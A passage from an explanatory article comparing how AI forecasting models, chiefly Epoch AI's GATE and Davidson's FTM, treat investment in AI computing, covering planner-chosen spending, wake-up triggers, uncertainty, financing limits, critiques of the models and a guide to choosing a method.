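| 50% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |

The 2 in the formula is a timescale in years, roughly the time from starting a chip factory to producing chips. The exponent of 4 is a judgement by Epoch AI, which used the standard exponent of 2 for ordinary capital but chose a much higher one for chips because their supply chain is so hard to expand. The planner must also replace the 30% of chips that fail each year.

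Steep costs make extra spending much less effective. From the model's starting stock of about 10²⁸ FLOP a year, spending $200 billion a year on chips adds computing power at a rate of 128% of that stock a year. Spending $25 trillion a year, 125 times as much, raises the rate to 545%, only about four times as fast. In the FTM, by contrast, the modeller enters the growth rate of chips directly, so spending doesn't affect it.

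### The investment the model recommends

Even with these costs, the planner spends enormous sums. When Epoch AI released *GATE* in March 2025, it reported that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level then. With the default settings, the planner immediately devoted 20% of output to AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year, a figure Epoch AI called unrealistic.

Three months later, Potlogea and Ho (2025), who helped build the model, put the best level of AI investment for 2025 slightly higher in *AI and explosive growth redux*, at $25 trillion, or about 24% of world output. Both results assume that the planner knows AI will eventually do everything, that software can replace people even in physical jobs without the cost of robots, and that the whole world follows one plan.

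The reasoning behind such figures does not depend on the model's details. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all work might produce at least that much. Bringing full automation forward by one year would therefore gain about $50 trillion. If consumption grows at 3%, the planner discounts this gain by about 9% a year, of which 5% is for the delay and 1.45 × 3% is because people will be richer. Having full automation a year sooner is then worth about $7.7 trillion today if it is 20 years away, and almost $20 trillion if it is ten years away.

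### What foresight does to wake-up

A planner who can do this sum does not need to see AI automate 6% of tasks, or any other share, before investing. The planner recognises AI's value from the start of the simulation, so there is no later wake-up moment. According to *GATE*, most of the investment comes before AI creates much value, and much of the money comes out of ordinary capital.

The jump in spending that wake-up stands for still happens, but in the first year. The model's estimate of actual spending on computing before the simulation starts is $200 billion a year, so $25 trillion would be more than a hundredfold increase. After that, AI's share of output can grow only about fourfold before it reaches 100%. In the FTM, by contrast, spending grows moderately until the trigger and then faster for years afterwards.

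A modeller who starts the FTM with wake-up already under way makes a similar assumption about when recognition happens, but spending still grows from its actual level. In Epoch AI's model, the planner can depart from the actual level of spending immediately, and the documentation warns that this can make results near the start quite different from the real world.

Real investors' behavior falls somewhere between the two models. They began to spend heavily well before AI came near the 6% trigger on the FTM's original curve. But AI capital spending in 2026, at close to $1 trillion a year, was only 4% of what the planner would have spent in 2025.

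### Why actual investment is so much lower

Potlogea and Ho say they are not entirely sure why the difference is so large. They tested whether doubt about AI or developers' failure to capture the benefits of their research could explain it.

To represent doubt, in one version of the model the planner faces a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it will automate everything. Combined with weaker rewards for research, this cut initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. That is still more than $16 trillion a year, so this much doubt is not nearly enough to explain why investment in 2025 was so much lower.

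A wake-up also reappears when the planner is uncertain how far automation will go. The two possible automation curves are identical up to 30%, so the planner can't learn which is right before then. Once AI passes 30%, the planner's probability of full automation rises from 50% to 100%, and the planner makes a new plan. The modeller has in effect set the trigger at 30% by choosing the planner's beliefs. Adding more curves, each with its own maximum, would produce a series of smaller wake-ups.

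Epoch AI's documentation illustrates this with an example in which investors give a 50% chance to AI stopping at half of all tasks, 30% to it stopping at 80%, and 20% to full automation. When AI passes the halfway point, the example splits the ruled-out 50% equally between the other two possibilities, which gives 55% and 45%. The rule in the technical paper keeps their original proportions, which gives 60% and 40%. The paper's rule follows the usual laws of probability, so a modeller should check which one the software uses.

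In both versions, the true curve is always the most optimistic one that investors consider possible, so they can only learn that AI is better than they expected. Neither version covers the case that a reversible trigger is meant for, in which investors spend trillions and then learn that automation has stalled.

#### Who gets the benefits

On their own, weaker rewards for research barely changed the investment for 2025. *GATE* represents them with the R&D wedge, ξ, a number by which the planner divides research spending when judging its effects. Potlogea and Ho set it to 10, which sounds as if developers keep only a tenth of the benefits.

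The effect is much weaker than that. In the model, the speed at which chips or algorithms improve is proportional to research spending raised to the power 0.14. Dividing the spending by 10 therefore divides the expected speed by 10^0.14, a drop of only 28%, whereas capturing only a tenth of the benefits would lower the reward by 90%. The paper's formula for the marginal return also leaves out a division by ξ and, taken literally, would make research look more rewarding as the wedge grows. The wedge does not apply to chips, although they are a large part of AI investment.

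So this test provides little evidence about Davidson's worry that competition between developers could leave customers with most of the benefit, and that developers might never recover what they spent on training. The planner avoids this problem because it counts gains to customers and developers equally. Testing that worry would require prices and competing firms, which the model lacks.

In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub writes that, setting aside the benefits of research that spill over to others, a planner's choices would match a market's if markets are sufficiently complete, meaning roughly that people can trade and insure against every future outcome. He recommends adding taxes, subsidies and other distortions to the model and studying how each changes the path of investment. Some distortions could increase it. For example, where one winner could take most of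 a market, firms may invest more than is good for society in the hope of a monopoly. Firms also ignore some of the harm that AI could do to others, so investment below the planner's level might be better for society than the model suggests.

#### Where the money would come from

The supply of savings also limits investment in AI. The world saves about 27% of its output each year, according to the figure *GATE* uses to estimate the capital stock. Investing 24% of output in AI would take nearly nine-tenths of those savings. Ordinary capital wears out at 6.5% a year, so maintaining a stock of $450 trillion costs about $29 trillion a year, more than a quarter of world output. Investing that much in AI would therefore require people to consume much less or let roads, houses and factories decay.

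The planner can order this spending, but no lender or government could. Savings belong to pension funds, households, companies and states, most of which want safe returns within a certain time, and AI developers would have to persuade all of them. The adjustment cost does not represent this difficulty, because it raises the price of chips but does not limit how much of world output the planner can spend.

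#### Whether the model is right

The remaining possibility is that investors are right to spend less and the model is wrong. Potlogea and Ho accept that investors may know important facts the model leaves out. They mention future regulation, heavy taxes on AI profits, and the unknown cost of automating physical work. People may also copy one another or assume that life will go on as normal, in which case the model could be right about AI's value but wrong about how people respond to it.

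The economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025), in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, are sceptical of the results. With its default settings, the model predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, and both economists put the chance of such growth at about one in a thousand. They call the curve relating computing power to automation arbitrary. They also object to using one number for how well any task can make up for a shortage of any other, since trimming hedges and driving buses need not combine in the same way as washing and cutting hair.

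Potlogea and Ho also consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They argue that growth still becomes rapid at some point under much less favourable assumptions. When the model includes doubt, the R&D wedge and workers who can never change tasks, output still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and faster near full automation. They are reluctant to keep adding obstacles until the results look sensible, because they would then be choosing assumptions to get the answer they wanted.

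This reply is fair for growth but not for investment, because the planner bases its 2025 spending on the whole automation curve, including parts no one has data on. If the curve is arbitrary, the $25 trillion figure is arbitrary too. Epoch AI lists the two inputs that set this curve among the most important in the model, along with the returns to hardware and software research.

Other critics think the model underestimates how fast AI could progress. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks it improves on earlier models, including Davidson's, in representing how AI revenue pays for more chip factories. But as far as he can tell, it in effect ignores AI that is faster or better than people at research. When he tried the website, its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than what he considered most likely. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the model rules out very rapid progress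 from software alone, and they take criticism from both sides as a reason for moderate confidence. Such criticism is weak evidence, however, because a model's assumptions can be too optimistic about investors and too pessimistic about software at the same time.

### Inferring beliefs from spending

A modeller can also infer what investors believe from what they spend. In a 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Wachter and Wachter use investment data and a model of rare productivity booms to estimate how much investors expect AI to add to economic growth. This evidence would be useful because published opinions differ so much. Wachter and Wachter contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years, with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who envisages spending on AI infrastructure of several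 trillion dollars a year by 2028 or 2029.

The difficulty with any such inference is that several beliefs can lead to the same spending. As a rough rule, an investor would pay up to:

chance of success × share of the benefits captured × value of success today

If bringing full automation forward by a year is worth the earlier figure of $7.7 trillion, an investor who expects to keep all the benefits but gives success a 10% chance would pay up to $770 billion. So would an investor who is certain of success but expects to keep only a tenth of the benefits. Only the first can have a wake-up, because an impressive demonstration could raise that investor's spending almost tenfold, while the second would learn nothing new from it.

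Evidence about profits would help distinguish weak capture from doubt as explanations for low investment. If AI companies kept raising their prices or margins as their systems improved, weak capture would become less likely and doubt more likely. A further surge in spending after a demonstration would then be more plausible.

### How other recent models treat spending

Several forecasts from 2025 and 2026 take future spending or computing power as given and do not model investors' motives. In the AI Futures model of December 2025, the modeller supplies the paths for computing power and human research labour. Progress in AI can speed up research in that model, but it does not lead to more chip purchases. Forethought's estimate of a software intelligence explosion leaves out growth in the number of chips to find out how far better software could go without it.

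Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extends current trends in investment and computing to the end of the decade, then considers how valuable AI would have to be to justify them. According to Epoch AI's summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025), investment in frontier training would exceed $100 billion in 2030 if the trend continued. AI developers' revenues would match that sum if they also stayed on trend. Epoch AI identifies a loss of willingness to invest as a risk, but finds little sign of one so far.

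Checking a fixed path against revenue takes little effort and can show that the path is unaffordable. It is less useful for showing that a path is likely, since revenue and investment are both rising partly because people expect AI to improve, and a disappointment could end both trends together.

A single spending path also hides how uncertain spending is. Epoch AI projects how many AI models will exceed various sizes of training run by 2030 under median, conservative and aggressive scenarios, each with its own investment in the largest run. The modeller can then see which conclusions hold in all three.

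Forecasters who expect current growth to end can build a slowdown into their models. The 2025 updates to the FTM do this, but say that fast growth might continue if AI already seemed very close to full automation. That exception is effectively a trigger, and a simulation with a fixed slowdown cannot include it. Even if AI reached 50% automation in such a simulation, growth in computing would keep slowing on the same schedule.

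### Choosing a method

| Method | What the modeller must supply | Question it answers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Trigger level, growth rates before and after, ceilings | How much does it matter when investors recognise AI's value? | Spending rises even if nobody can profit from it |
| Fixed path | Starting level, growth in each year, date of any slowdown | What could AI do if spending followed this path? | Spending does not respond to what AI turns out to be worth |
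| Investor's choice | Beliefs about automation, discount rate, value of extra consumption, returns to research, adjustment costs | How much would be worth spending, given those beliefs? | Spending can be far from reality if investors lack the planner's knowledge or power |

For the next two or three years, a fixed path is usually the best choice. Companies have already announced much of their spending and ordered many of their chips, so modelling their goals adds little. The modeller should run at least a low, a middle and a high path, and compare each with expected revenue.

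Over ten or twenty years, spending has to respond to AI somehow, and a trigger is the simplest way to make it do so. The FTM would be more realistic with a limit on funding as well:

spending on AI ≤ AI revenue × share reinvested + money from outside

If AI companies earned $1 trillion a year, reinvested half and raised another $300 billion from outside, they could spend at most $800 billion, whatever growth rate the modeller had chosen for the years after wake-up. The formula needs three new inputs, but companies' accounts provide evidence about all of them, which they don't for the share of tasks AI could automate. The formula also lets the modeller test Davidson's worry directly, by lowering the revenue AI companies earn from each automated task.

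A model of investors' decisions is most useful for checking whether the spending assumed by the other two methods would be worth the cost. The planner in *GATE* chooses to spend more on chips than Davidson's ceiling of 10% of world output, even though that ceiling looks extreme beside actual budgets. If spending stops well short of the ceiling, the likelier reasons are doubt, weak profits or a lack of finance, and modelling these explicitly is better than lowering the ceiling to represent them all.
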